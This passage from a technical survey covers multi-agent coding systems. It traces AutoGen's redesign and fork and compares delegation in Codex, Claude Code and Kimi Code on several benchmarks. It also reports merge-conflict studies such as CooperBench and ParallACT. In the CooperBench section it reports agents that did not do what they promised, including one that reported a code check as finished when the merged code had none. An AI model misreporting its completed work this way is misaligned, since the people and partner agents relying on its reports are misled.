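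The group can also fail if the manager picks the wrong speaker. Suppose the critic finds a bug, but the manager picks the code executor instead of the engineer. The executor runs the old script again, the output looks normal, and the group may take it as evidence that the bug is gone.

### The rewrite and the fork

In Microsoft's *AutoGen v0.4* announcement of January 2025, the developers acknowledged that users had struggled with the framework's architecture, its inefficient programming interface and its limited tools for debugging and intervening. They had redesigned the whole library to use the actor model, an established approach to running many processes at once in which components communicate only through messages. In a talk on the redesign, also titled *AutoGen v0.4*, Bansal explained that the new version separates how messages are delivered from how agents handle them. Agents can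 therefore run in different processes or programming languages, and developers can observe and control the messages between them. A simpler layer on top kept the assistant, user proxy and group chat from earlier versions.

By then the project had split. According to Saplin's *Microsoft Autogen Has Split in 2... Wait 3... No, 4 Parts*, some of the original creators left Microsoft's project in September 2024 and made their own copy of the code, which became AG2 that November. AG2 took over the `autogen` and `pyautogen` package names on PyPI, the public index of Python software, so people who installed `autogen` got AG2's code rather than Microsoft's. Chi Wang and Qingyun Wu, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, administer AG2.

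AG2 has since moved away from the 2023 design too, though it still maintains the original classes as a separate package named AG2 Classic. In the main version, which had reached 1.3.4 by late November 2026, agents communicate over channels with different rules, through a hub that logs every message. A "consulting" channel closes after one question and one reply, but a "conversation" channel never closes by itself, so the programmer has to count the messages and close it. The nearest equivalent to a group chat is now a graph that specifies which agent may follow which.

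### Microsoft Agent Framework

In October 2025, Microsoft merged AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, its toolkit for connecting language models to business software, to form the Microsoft Agent Framework. In Microsoft's *AutoGen Update*, the maintainer Eric Zhu said that AutoGen would keep receiving critical bug fixes and security patches but no significant new features. Microsoft's *AutoGen* page now describes the project as in maintenance mode and "community managed going forward", and directs new users to the Agent Framework.

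Microsoft (2026) released version 1.0 of the successor on 3 April and committed to long-term support. Group chat is still one of several patterns for combining agents, alongside fixed sequences, parallel work and handoffs. A preview feature lets developers include Claude Code or GitHub Copilot as one agent in a larger workflow. On 1 December, Dresher (2026) described the general release of an extension for durable execution, which lets runs survive interruptions, in *Engineering Durable AI Agents for Production*.

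### Why frameworks moved to graphs with saved state

The Agent Framework is built around a graph. Each node is an agent, an ordinary function or a smaller workflow, and each edge carries a particular type of data from one node to another. A graph for fixing bugs might run from an engineer agent to a function that runs the tests, then back to the engineer if the tests fail or on to a reviewer if they pass. No model has to choose the test function as the next speaker, and the reviewer receives the patch without the engineer's earlier attempts.

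AutoGen already had an experimental graph feature, GraphFlow, but it broadcast every message to all agents and used edges only to determine which agent went next. Microsoft's migration guide lists the change to targeted messages as a main difference between AutoGen and the new framework. Because the new framework's edges specify types, it can also detect mismatches, such as a node that expects text but receives an image.

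Saved state matters most for long jobs. The Agent Framework can store a checkpoint containing each node's state, the shared data, any undelivered messages and the current position in the graph. If the computer crashes two hours into a run, the run can resume from the last checkpoint. Checkpoints also let a workflow ask a person for approval and wait until the next day for an answer. The migration guide describes AutoGen's teams as lacking both abilities, though the version 0.4 announcement listed saving progress and resuming paused actions among its new features. The practical difference may be that checkpoints are now automatic and cover the whole graph.

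Developers can also inspect a graph before running it. Microsoft argues that steps and handoffs are hard to review and change when they are scattered through a program's code, and it now lets developers define them in a separate text file. A reviewer can check from this file that no path leads from the engineer to the release without passing the tests. In a group chat, the path depends on what a model chooses during the run, so a reviewer can't check this in advance.

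Microsoft makes these practical arguments while promoting its own product, and it offers no experiment showing that graphs solve more tasks than conversations. The migration guide's list of what a checkpoint restores includes the workflow's own data but not the files in a repository, so a node that edited code just before a crash may repeat the edit when the run resumes. The programmer also has to define the graph's edges in advance, which is difficult when the parts of a task only become clear after an agent has started on it.

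## Subagents: a lead agent that divides the work as it goes

A lead agent can start a task alone, find out what parts the task has and then start a subagent for each one. A subagent is an agent with its own conversation and a single assignment. The lead agent decides during the run how many subagents to start, when to start them and what each should do, whereas in MetaGPT and AutoGen a programmer defined the team before the run began. At the end, the lead agent combines the results.

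The lead agent delegates work through an ordinary tool call. In the notation of the agent loop, the action aₜ is a request to start a subagent with a written assignment, and the observation oₜ is the subagent's final message. The subagent may take 40 steps in between, but only this action and observation are added to the lead agent's history.

People still influence when the lead agent delegates. According to OpenAI, Codex delegates when the user asks or when a project's `AGENTS.md` file calls for it, while ChatGPT Work, a related product, can delegate without being asked at its Ultra setting. In Claude Code, the model decides by comparing the task with short descriptions of the available subagents. Users can write those descriptions and give each type of subagent its own instructions, tools and model, so a team may still include a reviewer that someone designed in advance.

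### What a subagent receives and returns

A Claude Code subagent starts with instructions for its type, a task message from the lead agent, the project's `CLAUDE.md` files and a snapshot of the repository's state. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that the subagent cannot see the user's conversation with the lead agent or the files the lead agent has read. Kimi Code, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a similar design. Its *Agents and subagents* page describes a subagent that takes a task description, works in its own context and returns its conclusion.

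The task message therefore has to contain everything from the conversation that the subagent needs. Suppose a user has told the lead agent never to rename a public function in the date library, and the lead agent asks a subagent to tidy up `convert.py`. If the message omits the rule, the subagent may rename `from_day_of_year` and break every program that calls it. Compaction can lose a user's rules in the same way.

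The subagent's searches, test logs and failed attempts stay in its own conversation, and only its final message goes back to the lead agent. OpenAI's *Subagents* gives context rot as the main reason for this, since the extra output would bury the user's requirements and decisions. This also saves tokens. Suppose a subagent reads 60,000 tokens of code to find out which files call `day_of_year`, and answers in 300 tokens. If the lead agent then takes 50 more steps, the harness resends 50 × 300 = 15,000 tokens. If the lead agent had read the code itself, the harness would have resent 50 × 60,000 = 3 million. The real saving is smaller, because caching makes resent tokens cheaper and the harness also resends the subagent's own history while it works.

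Gaps in a short answer are also hard to notice. If the search missed a file that calls the function under another name, the list still looks complete. The lead agent can resume a finished subagent, which keeps its full history, and ask it a further question, but the lead agent first needs some reason to suspect a problem.

Subagents in Claude Code start fresh, with one exception called a fork. A fork inherits the whole conversation, so the lead agent doesn't have to explain the background, but the fork also gets the clutter that a fresh subagent avoids. Forks reuse the lead agent's prompt cache.

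### How Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code delegate

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, compare the delegation mechanisms of three coding products.

In Codex, the lead agent starts subagents one at a time and gets control back immediately. It continues with its own work, exchanges messages with the subagents and uses each result as it arrives. It needs only one assignment to start a subagent, so it often delegates before it has planned the rest of the task.

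In Claude Code, the lead agent writes a program that starts the subagents in stages. The feature dates from late May 2026, according to Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026). This script for the date library follows an example in Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*:

```javascript
const found = await agent('List every file that calls day_of_year.', {
  schema: {
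    type: 'object', required: ['files'],
    properties: { files: { type: 'array', items: { type: 'string' } } },
  },
})

const reports = await pipeline(found.files, file =>
  agent(`Check how ${file} uses day_of_year.`, { label: file }),
)

return reports.filter(Boolean)
```

One subagent finds the files, and then the script starts another subagent for each file. The script stores intermediate results in variables, so the lead agent's context receives only what the last line returns. Anthropic calls this a dynamic workflow. The order of steps is fixed once the script starts, as in any workflow, but a model wrote the script after seeing the task.

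The last line discards empty results. The script gets an empty result when an unrecoverable error stops a subagent, so if one of 30 checks fails this way, the lead agent receives 29 reports and no warning. A more careful script would compare the number of reports with the number of files.

In Kimi Code, the lead agent launches a batch of subagents from a shared template and gives each its own assignment. It then waits for all of them to finish and receives one combined report.

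These mechanisms lead to very different amounts of parallel work. The last two rows of the table cover the hard tasks in LoopsBench, a benchmark of long software projects whose parts depend on one another.

| | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point in the run when the first subagent starts (median) | 4.0% | 22.1% | 26.0% |
| Share of the run with two or more subagents active (median) | 23.9% | 52.7% | 15.6% |
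| Subagents started per hard LoopsBench task (mean) | about 4 | 134 | 67 |
| Most subagents active at once on those tasks (mean) | about 2 | 25 | 37 |

In almost a quarter of its runs, Codex started subagents that never ran at the same time as one another. Its parallel work often involves only the lead agent and one subagent.

### Agent teams in Claude Code

Subagents normally report only to the agent that started them. Claude Code also has agent teams, an experimental feature that is off by default. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a lead session that starts several teammates, each a full Claude Code session with its own context. Teammates message each other directly by name, and the user can write to any of them.

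A shared task list coordinates the work. Each task is pending, in progress or completed, and it can depend on other tasks. No teammate can claim a task before its dependencies are complete, and a file lock prevents two teammates from claiming the same one. MetaGPT's roles also waited for their inputs, but here the lead agent writes the tasks during the run and any free teammate can take the next one. Teammates sometimes fail to mark a task as completed, which blocks every task that depends on it.

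Anthropic recommends starting with three to five teammates and giving each its own set of files. It advises against teams for sequential work or for edits to the same file, and warns that teams use significantly more tokens than a single session. It suggests using a team when the cause of a bug is unknown, with each teammate investigating a different explanation and trying to disprove the others', because a single agent tends to stop at the first plausible one. The argument is sensible, but Anthropic offers no measurements to support it, and Li and colleagues did not test agent teams.

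### The same tasks with delegation on and off

Li and colleagues ran 354 tasks in each of the three products, once with delegation enabled and once without, for a total of 2,124 runs. The runs used 11.2 billion tokens, worth $20,780 at standard prices. Codex ran GPT-5.4, Claude Code ran Claude Opus 5 and Kimi Code ran Kimi K3. Of the 354 tasks, 100 were short tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the rest came from four benchmarks of longer work. In one of these, RepoZero, agents rewrite Python packages in JavaScript, or C code in Rust. Each cell below gives the share of tasks solved without delegation, then with it.

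| Benchmark (tasks) | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (100) | 71.0% → 71.0% | 83.0% → 59.0% | 77.0% → 59.0% |
| RepoZero (150) | 40.0% → 40.7% | 42.7% → 26.7% | 37.3% → 38.7% |
| NL2Repo-Bench (26) | 34.6% → 57.7% | 57.7% → 65.4% | 57.7% → 46.2% |
| ProgramBench (50) | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| LoopsBench (28) | 21.4% → 25.0% | 7.1% → 21.4% | 25.0% → 25.0% |

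Delegation hurt performance most on SWE-bench Verified, where the typical solution is a small patch with few independent parts. Claude Code's score fell by 24 percentage points, but it was running in a mode called ultracode, which pushes it to plan a workflow for every substantial task. Anthropic itself recommends making quick, targeted changes in the main conversation. The result is a good reason not to leave such a mode on for ordinary bug fixes, but it is weaker evidence about a lead agent that is free to delegate rarely.

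On LoopsBench, Claude Code solved six tasks with delegation and two without it, gaining four and losing none. If delegation made no difference and each changed result was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all four would go the same way one time in eight. The average share of tests passed also rose for all three products, by 2.9 to 6.0 points, which makes a real benefit on these tasks more likely.

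With delegation, Codex solved 154 of the 354 tasks, up from 146, while Claude Code fell from 164 to 122 and Kimi Code from 155 to 136. Only the two declines are statistically significant. Li and colleagues conclude that delegation helps most on long tasks, but the three products together solved slightly fewer of those tasks with it (223) than without it (234), because Claude Code's losses on RepoZero outweighed the gains elsewhere.

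Each product attempted each task only once per mode, so some of the differences between modes are luck. On SWE-bench Verified, Codex solved nine tasks only with delegation and nine others only without it. Two identical runs of one agent can also solve different tasks, as *The Devil Is in the Interface* showed with repeated attempts. Li and colleagues interpret successes unique to delegation as a sign that it extends what agents can do, but measuring how much of the difference comes from delegation would require repeated runs in each mode.

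The effect on token use is much clearer. Delegation multiplied it by 1.41 in Claude Code, 2.36 in Kimi Code and 3.31 in Codex. Codex solved more tasks overall with delegation, but it used 24.12 million tokens per solved task, compared with 7.69 million without delegation.

Delegation didn't usually save time either. Mean runtime was longer with delegation in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and benchmark, partly because the agents did far more work. On NL2Repo-Bench, for example, Claude Code ran 335 shell commands per task with delegation, compared with 35 without it. Among the 366 cases that a product solved both with and without delegation, delegation was faster in 102, and at least 20% faster in 46.

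### How time limits affected the results

Both modes had the same time limit, so any time spent on coordination left less for working on the code. Li and colleagues state the limit, 40 minutes, for only one ProgramBench task, but the average run times suggest that it applied more widely. With delegation, Claude Code averaged 39.3 minutes on RepoZero, 39.0 on NL2Repo-Bench and 38.9 on ProgramBench, so most of those runs probably continued until the harness stopped them.

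On RepoZero, Claude Code averaged only 29.0 minutes without delegation, so much of its fall from 42.7% to 26.7% may come from unfinished work. A longer time limit might have narrowed the gap. A time limit may also have affected the results on SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Opus 5 solved only 83% of the tasks even without delegation, while Vals AI recorded 97% with mini-SWE-agent.

ProgramBench provides little evidence about delegation in Claude Code or Kimi Code, because both averaged 38 to 40 minutes with or without it and passed under 2% of the tests. Codex finished in about 24 minutes and passed more than half. Kimi Code's runs on this benchmark are also the only comparison in which delegation didn't lengthen the mean runtime. They averaged 39.9 minutes with delegation and 40.1 without, apparently because both sets of runs hit the same limit.

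The time limits also complicate one of the study's main findings. Li and colleagues found that delegation helped more on benchmarks with larger programs, with effects on the share of tests passed ranging from a loss of 8.29 points on RepoZero to a gain of 4.31 points on LoopsBench. But the loss on RepoZero comes almost entirely from Claude Code, which was running out of time. LoopsBench must have had a longer limit, since Claude Code's runs there averaged 91.5 minutes with delegation. Either the larger programs or the extra time could explain the better results.

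### Twenty subagents and one deadline

The ProgramBench task with the stated 40-minute limit was to rebuild seqtk, a command-line program for processing biological sequences. Kimi Code's lead agent began well by studying the original program and writing the code that every command would need, including a reader for sequence files and a dispatcher that passes each command to the right function.

After 17.5 minutes, the lead agent assigned 22 commands to 20 subagents. Each subagent received its own source files, the shared interface and instructions to compare its output with the original program's. All 20 started within 11 seconds, and the lead agent waited for all of them to finish. It had assumed that a subagent could run for two hours, although only 22.5 minutes of the task remained.

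Two subagents reported back, at 22.3 and 26.7 minutes. The lead agent made no further tool calls, and the other 18 subagents were still running when the deadline stopped them. Five of those had written their source files but had not reported that they were done. The submitted program compiled but lacked several commands, including `seq`, so a test that called `seq` got an "unrecognized command" error. The program passed 92 of 440 tests.

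Dividing seqtk by command was reasonable, because each command can work without most of the others. The mistake was to wait for every subagent. If each of *n* subagents independently has a chance *p* of finishing in time, the chance that all of them finish is

pⁿ

With *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 20, this is about 36%. Waiting for all the results therefore gets riskier as the batch grows, even when each subagent is reliable. If the lead agent had stopped waiting after 15 minutes, it would have had more than seven minutes to collect the finished files, write some of the missing commands and test the program.

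The program passed 21% of its tests, a good result for Kimi Code, which averaged 1.7% across the 50 ProgramBench tasks with delegation and 1.5% without.

### Four classes of coordination failure

Li and colleagues read all 1,062 runs with delegation, alongside the matching runs without it. Two people labelled each run independently. Their agreement was 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers found 804 coordination problems in 650 runs and sorted them into 28 patterns and four classes.

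| Class | Share of problems | Most common pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Shared state and merging | 33.2% | One agent overwrites another's output files |
| Execution governance | 29.0% | A subagent stops before finishing its work |
| Task division | 28.5% | Too many subagents use up the available time |
| Context | 9.3% | A retry starts again without the earlier findings |

The three most common patterns account for half of all the problems. Two of them, subagents stopping too early and subagents using up the time, make up 35%, and both depend on the time limits.

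*Shared state and merging.* While Codex was rewriting Clipper, a geometry library, in Rust, the lead agent wrote and built the main file, and a subagent then replaced it with a version organised differently. The lead agent noticed and had to reconcile the two versions. Agents writing to the same files at once caused 62.9% of Codex's problems, which fits its design, since the lead agent keeps working alongside its subagents. Yet Codex was the only product that solved more tasks with delegation than without it. The lead agent may often be able to repair overwritten files if it notices them in time, as it did here.

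*Execution governance.* The seqtk run belongs in this class because the lead agent divided the work sensibly but then managed its subagents badly. In another run, Claude Code had already built, checked and delivered a Rust version of a small library. Near the deadline it began a ten-minute wait for an unfinished subagent, and the harness stopped it before it could give its final answer. The code still passed all 39 tests. A run can therefore have a coordination problem and still complete its task, so the 650 runs with problems should not be counted as 650 failures caused by delegation.

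*Task division.* Claude Code and Kimi Code both failed to rebuild tailspin, a program that highlights log files. Claude Code started subagents to investigate ten areas of the program's behaviour, then added critics to check them. It was still investigating at the deadline, and its own unfinished code didn't compile. Kimi Code had 17 subagents study the program and assigned none of them to write code. Its lead agent waited for their reports and ran out of time while planning, so the result passed 0 of 785 tests. Both results still depended on the work of one agent, despite the number of subagents.

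Kimi Code had some subagents write a Python file-handling library and others write its tests, without giving them a complete interface to follow. One subagent's code returned a file's permissions as an integer, while the tests expected text such as "755". The first combined test run had nine failures, which the lead agent had to resolve. A lead agent that divides work during the run needs to specify the type of each result before it starts the subagents, as MetaGPT's architect does for its engineer.

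### Conditions under which delegation helped

Li and colleagues studied successful delegation by examining 131 pairs of runs in which the run with delegation did better than the single-agent run. It passed more tests, solved a task that the single agent had not, or finished at least 20% and at least 60 seconds sooner without passing fewer tests. Because the researchers selected only pairs with these results, the examples show how delegation can help but not how often it does.

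Some pairs did better because the parts of the task were separate and the lead agent combined all of them. When Kimi Code rebuilt the text-extraction library justext, the lead agent wrote the central algorithm and eight subagents handled supporting files and checks. Both modes passed every test, but delegation cut the time from 734 seconds to 468. The division also has to cover the whole task. When Kimi Code attempted another library, verifiers, five subagents received parsers, documentation, examples and other parts, but no agent received the core module, and the package passed no tests.

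Delegation also helped when several agents attempted the same problem and the lead agent could compare the results. Codex's lead agent and a subagent each built a replacement for Halite, a programming game. The lead agent kept most of its own version and added the subagent's handling of maps. The combined program passed 292 of 391 tests, while the program Codex built without delegation didn't compile and passed none. Part of the difference may come from having two attempts instead of one.

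In other pairs, a subagent checked an assumption early enough for the lead agent to act on the answer. One LoopsBench task included an exercise in recovering a secret key from digital signatures that had reused a random number. While the lead agent built the rest of the project, a subagent found that the calculation needed a particular constant of the P-256 curve, the mathematical structure behind the signatures. The lead agent corrected its method and passed every check, while the run without delegation failed.

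## Several agents changing one codebase

Shared files and merging caused a third of the coordination problems that Li and colleagues found in runs with subagents. Human programmers manage the same problems with version control, software that records every change to a project and combines changes made in parallel. Like human programmers, coding agents mostly use Git for this.

### Branches, working copies and merges

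Git stores a project's history as a chain of commits. A commit is a saved state of all the files, with a note about what changed and a link to the commit before it. A branch is a named line of commits. The accepted version of a project is usually on a branch called `main`. A programmer who starts a new feature creates a separate branch so that the unfinished work doesn't affect anyone else.

A working copy is the folder of files that a person or agent edits. If two agents share one, one can overwrite the other's edits, or run the tests while the other is halfway through a change. To avoid this, each agent can have its own working copy. This can be a clone, which also copies the project's history, or a worktree, which is an extra folder attached to the same stored history.

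To merge two branches, Git finds the last commit they have in common and compares each branch with it. If only one branch changed a line, Git takes the change. If both branches changed the line the same way, Git applies the change once. If they changed it differently, Git stops and marks the conflict, and a person or an agent has to decide what the line should be.

If one agent changes `month >= 2` to `month > 2` in the date library while another rewrites the same line to call a new function, Git cannot combine the two versions automatically. If the second agent had edited a different file, Git would have merged both changes without reporting a conflict.

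### Textual and semantic conflicts

The collision on that line is a textual conflict. Git finds textual conflicts by comparing lines, without running the program. It therefore misses semantic conflicts, in which two patches merge cleanly but do not work together.

Suppose one agent has to write a function `holidays`, and another has to write code that uses it.

```python
# holidays.py, by the first agent
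def holidays(year):
    return [f"{year}-01-01", f"{year}-12-25"]

# names.py, by the second agent
from holidays import holidays

def holiday_name(date):
    return holidays(date[:4])[date]
```

The first agent's function returns a list of dates. The second agent expected a dictionary mapping each date to a name, and tested its code with a stand-in that returned one. Each agent's tests pass, and Git merges the changes because they are in separate files. The first call to `holiday_name("2026-12-25")` then crashes, because Python can't use a date string to look up an item in a list. This example follows one in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026).

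Merged changes can also produce wrong results without crashing. Xia, Wu and Park (2026) describe an example in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*. One agent speeds up a shop's price lookup by keeping copies of prices in memory, and makes the existing update function discard outdated copies. Another agent adds a bulk update function that writes directly to the database, so the outdated copies remain. After the merge, a price that the bulk update lowers from 100 to 80 still shows as 100. Only a test that uses both the price lookup and the bulk update would catch this, and neither agent had a reason to write one.

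### CooperBench: two agents with one feature each

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) tests how well pairs of agents handle such conflicts. It has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. Two agents start from the same version of a library, and each builds one feature. The features involve overlapping code but are compatible, which the researchers showed by writing a joint solution. In 77.3% of tasks, the separate reference solutions for the two features conflict.

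Each agent works in its own container for up to 100 actions. It can't see the other agent's code but can send messages at any time. The test program then merges the two patches, using a small model to settle trivial differences such as indentation, and runs the hidden tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if all the tests pass.

With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs of agents succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that built both features. The paper's abstract gives a smaller fall of 30%, averaged across models. That average includes two Qwen models that did poorly even when one agent built both features, so their success rates could not fall as far.

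The difficulty of the programming doesn't explain the failures. In the version of their paper for an October 2026 conference, Khatua and colleagues report that the best models still failed about half the time as a pair, even when each agent could build its own feature alone. Under the same restrictions, pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks while agents solved three, so dividing the work did not make the tasks impossible.

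In a small test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each added agent brought another feature, some decline was inevitable. Assuming features succeed independently, a rate of 68.6% for two implies about 83% for each, which would give 57% for three and 47% for four. The measured rates were lower, which suggests that coordination also got harder.

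### Why messages reduced conflicts but not failures

Agents in CooperBench spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. For most of the models, messages significantly reduced merge conflicts, but pairs that could send them succeeded no more often than pairs that could not.

Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing where agents edit from what they build. Textual conflicts are about location, so a message such as "I will change lines 40 to 60 of this file" helps prevent them. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, the conflict rate was 29.4%, compared with 51.5% otherwise. This is a correlation, but it held at seven of eight levels of difficulty. Runs without conflicts also contained more line numbers and file names. But agreeing on where to edit doesn't settle what a function returns or what its parameters mean. In one failed run, the agents agreed on exactly which lines each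 would edit but never discussed the parameter values their code should use.

Clear messages didn't always change what the recipient did. In 42% of the 50 failed runs the researchers read, an agent described its work and its partner carried on as if that work did not exist. In another 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. One agent said it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it as finished, but the merged code had no such check. Its partner couldn't have verified this because it had no access to the first agent's files.

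Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reproduces a similar exchange. One agent warned its partner that adding a section header and the first agent's code to the partner's branch would cause a merge conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's code.

Giving agents access to each other's code helps them check claims they otherwise couldn't verify, but it causes a new problem. CooperBench (2026) published a rerun in May with GPT-5.5, in which the agents could exchange code through Git. Pairs passed 51% of tasks, compared with 56% for a single agent. In 32% of cases, both agents submitted identical patches because they had pulled in each other's work until both copies contained only one of the two features.

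The same rerun tested pairs with a lead agent, a shared task list and a shared notes file. The lead built its own feature, then merged its partner's into it and reran the tests. These pairs passed 61% of tasks, although their patches conflicted more often (79%, against 56% for pairs without a lead). Conflicts did less harm when one agent was responsible for resolving them. With the extra work, the median task took 4 minutes 23 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 50 seconds for a single agent. When these pairs failed, the combined code was usually too broken to run any tests.

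### ParallACT: agents working for different people

The agents in CooperBench know that they are teammates. In a large company, though, two programmers may each give an agent a task without knowing about the other. Mediratta and colleagues built ParallACT, a benchmark released in November 2026, for this situation. Each of its 155 instances has two separate requests for the same codebase, one from SWE-bench Pro and one new. The researchers wrote their own tests and checked them against reference solutions, which should limit the effect of the faults OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro.

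In the 85 *contradictory* instances, both requests require changes to the same code, and Git can't combine those changes automatically. For example, one user wants a list sorted ignoring capitalization, and another wants the option of descending order. One line of code can do both, but only if someone writes it with both requests in mind. In the 70 *complementary* instances, the two agents have to agree on an interface, as in the holiday example.

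The table shows the share of instances in which the final code satisfied both requests. Claude Opus 4.8 ran on 85 of the 155 instances, 50 contradictory and 35 complementary. The figures for the open models are averages over six combinations of model and harness on all 155 instances.

| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open models, contradictory | Open models, complementary |
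|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% |
| Two agents in parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
| In parallel, told that another agent exists | 26% | 60% | 19% | 58% |
| In parallel, with messages | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% |
| In parallel, with messages at set checkpoints | 22% | 71% | 27% | 64% |
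| In parallel, with messages and both requests | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% |

Parallel work did badly even though the researchers tried three ways of merging each pair of patches and counted a success if any merge worked.

Better programming by each agent would not have closed the gap. A single Opus 4.8 agent that had both requests and could run the hidden tests solved 98% of the contradictory instances. Two parallel agents that could each run the tests for their own request solved 38%.

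Taking turns recovered most of the loss. The second agent started from the first agent's finished code, so it could see what it had to preserve. Taking turns used about as many tokens as parallel work, but the second agent's wait gave up the time that parallel work is supposed to save. Giving each agent a second turn raised the cost by a third or more and did not significantly improve results.

Showing the second agent a history of the first agent's edits raised the rate of overwriting from 15% to 30% of handoffs. Agents that saw the history often compared the edits with their own request, judged them to be failed attempts at it, and replaced them. Agents that didn't see it sometimes treated the earlier code as existing behaviour and built on it.

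Telling an agent that another one existed made no significant difference for Opus 4.8, and messages helped only a little. The best version for Opus 4.8 gave each agent a private inbox and set checkpoints. It reached 32% and 77%, but used more than twice as many tokens as a single agent on the contradictory instances.

The content of the messages was mostly good. In 88% of the contradictory runs, the agents discussed the code they were both about to change, and in 59% they reached a concrete agreement. But they checked for messages mainly at the start and end of a turn, so they read only 21% to 23% of them before their first edit and never read about a third. A harness could partly fix this by inserting messages into the conversation. CooperBench's harness did so, but its agents still failed.

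When each agent also received the other's request, the agents assigned the disputed code to one of them in 85% of contradictory runs. Those runs passed 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. In 15% of conversations, one agent did both jobs while the other withdrew.

### Inability to coordinate and failure to share

An agent may lack information because its partner didn't realise the agent needed it, or because its partner didn't send it when asked. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, separated these two causes using a simple game with no programming, in which ten agents needed information from one another to finish tasks. Agents lost nothing by sharing, and the instructions told all of them to maximise the group's revenue.

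When the game automatically answered every request, OpenAI's o3 achieved 95% of the best possible result, so it could ask for information and use it. When the game made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it achieved 15%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 80% and 91% in the same two tests, which suggests a different weakness. Explicit instructions helped models that played badly, and a small reward for sharing helped those that withheld information.

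The separation is imperfect. The smaller o3-mini scored 50% when it controlled both sides but only 17% when the game made its requests, so automating the requests may have changed how models behaved. All the models date from 2025.

### Assigning files and merge order in advance

A coordinator can try to prevent conflicts before any agent starts. Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, tests a planner that does this on a benchmark called NP-Bench. Let σ(w) be the files that task *w* will change and c(w) the interfaces it relies on. Two tasks may run at the same time only if

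σ(wᵢ) ∩ σ(wⱼ) = ∅

which means that they change no file in common. Task *i* merges before task *j* if

σ(wᵢ) ∩ c(wⱼ) ≠ ∅

so whoever changes an interface finishes before whoever uses it. The first rule is aimed at textual conflicts and the second at semantic ones.

In the main test, one agent replaced an invoice field holding dollars with a field named `amountCents`. Another agent, working in its own copy of the codebase, wrote code that added up invoices. With Claude Opus 4.8, the merged program was wrong in all 15 runs without coordination and in all 15 runs where the second agent was vaguely warned that a teammate might be editing the file. It was right in all 15 runs with the planner. The planner also worked in all five runs with GPT-5-Codex and in three of five with Claude Haiku 4.5.

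However, the planner told the second agent exactly what the new field would look like and the warning did not, so the result shows the value of that information at least as much as the value of scheduling. Muku also listed each task's files and interfaces by hand, but on a real project nobody may know which files a task will touch until an agent has investigated it. In a small test, though, none of the five agents edited a file reserved for another.

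### Showing agents the finished change

Xia, Wu and Park tested the effect of the information more directly. They took 12 real helper functions from Django, a Python web framework, and wrote patches that renamed each one, added a required argument or changed what it returned. GPT-5.5 then wrote code that used the old version. The patches merged cleanly, but the combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs (97%). When the agent first received a short message describing the finished change, this failure occurred in 19 of 108 runs (18%).

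This result is much better than what free-form messages achieved in CooperBench and ParallACT, but here a program generated the messages from a change that was already complete. An agent that is still working can describe only its plan, which may change.

The researchers also looked for semantic conflicts in real work. They collected 417 pairs of Django pull requests, which are patches submitted for review, and had agents redo both patches in each pair separately. Only one of 834 runs failed because the patches were combined. The researchers had earlier run fewer tests on single patches than on merged ones, which made existing faults look like conflicts.

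Those 417 pairs are not a representative sample of parallel development, because the researchers kept only pairs whose original patches merged without a textual conflict, and reviewers may already have made the patches compatible. Still, the result helps balance those from CooperBench and ParallACT, whose designers selected tasks that require coordination. None of these studies measures how often unreviewed parallel agents break each other's code in everyday work.

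### Checking every merge

Agents' changes can conflict even when the agents edit different files. Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026), in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, examined 715 pairs of agents' pull requests as part of a benchmark called MergeGym. Of the 167 pairs with textual conflicts, 79 (47.3%) had no edited files in common.

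Two agents' branches can conflict in a file that only one of the agents edited if the branches start from different points in the project's history. Suppose the first agent starts on Monday and edits `core.py`. On Tuesday, a programmer changes the same lines on `main`. The second agent then starts from Tuesday's version and edits only `convert.py`. When Git merges the two branches, it compares both with their last common commit, which is Monday's. Since that commit, the second branch has gained Tuesday's change to `core.py`, which conflicts with the first agent's edit.

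The researchers could rebuild 48 of the 79 pairs as if both agents had started from the common commit, and all 48 then merged cleanly. So assigning separate files works against textual conflicts if every agent starts from the same commit, but is less reliable when they start at different times.

A trial merge takes a median of 0.02 seconds. A team of *k* agents has k(k − 1)/2 pairs of branches, or 120 for 16 agents, so a harness could check them all in a few seconds. Subramanian and colleagues built models to predict which pairs would conflict, but they advise checking every pair when the check is this fast. A merge without conflicts can still produce a broken program, so the harness also has to build the merged program and run its tests, which takes longer and catches only what the tests cover.

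### Isolated copies with frequent merging

*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) combines several of these remedies. A manager agent works out which parts of a task depend on which others, and assigns a part only after everything it depends on has been merged. Each engineer agent works in its own worktree and runs the relevant tests before it commits. The manager then merges the commit into `main`. If the merge causes a conflict, the engineer agent that caused it pulls the latest version and resolves it.

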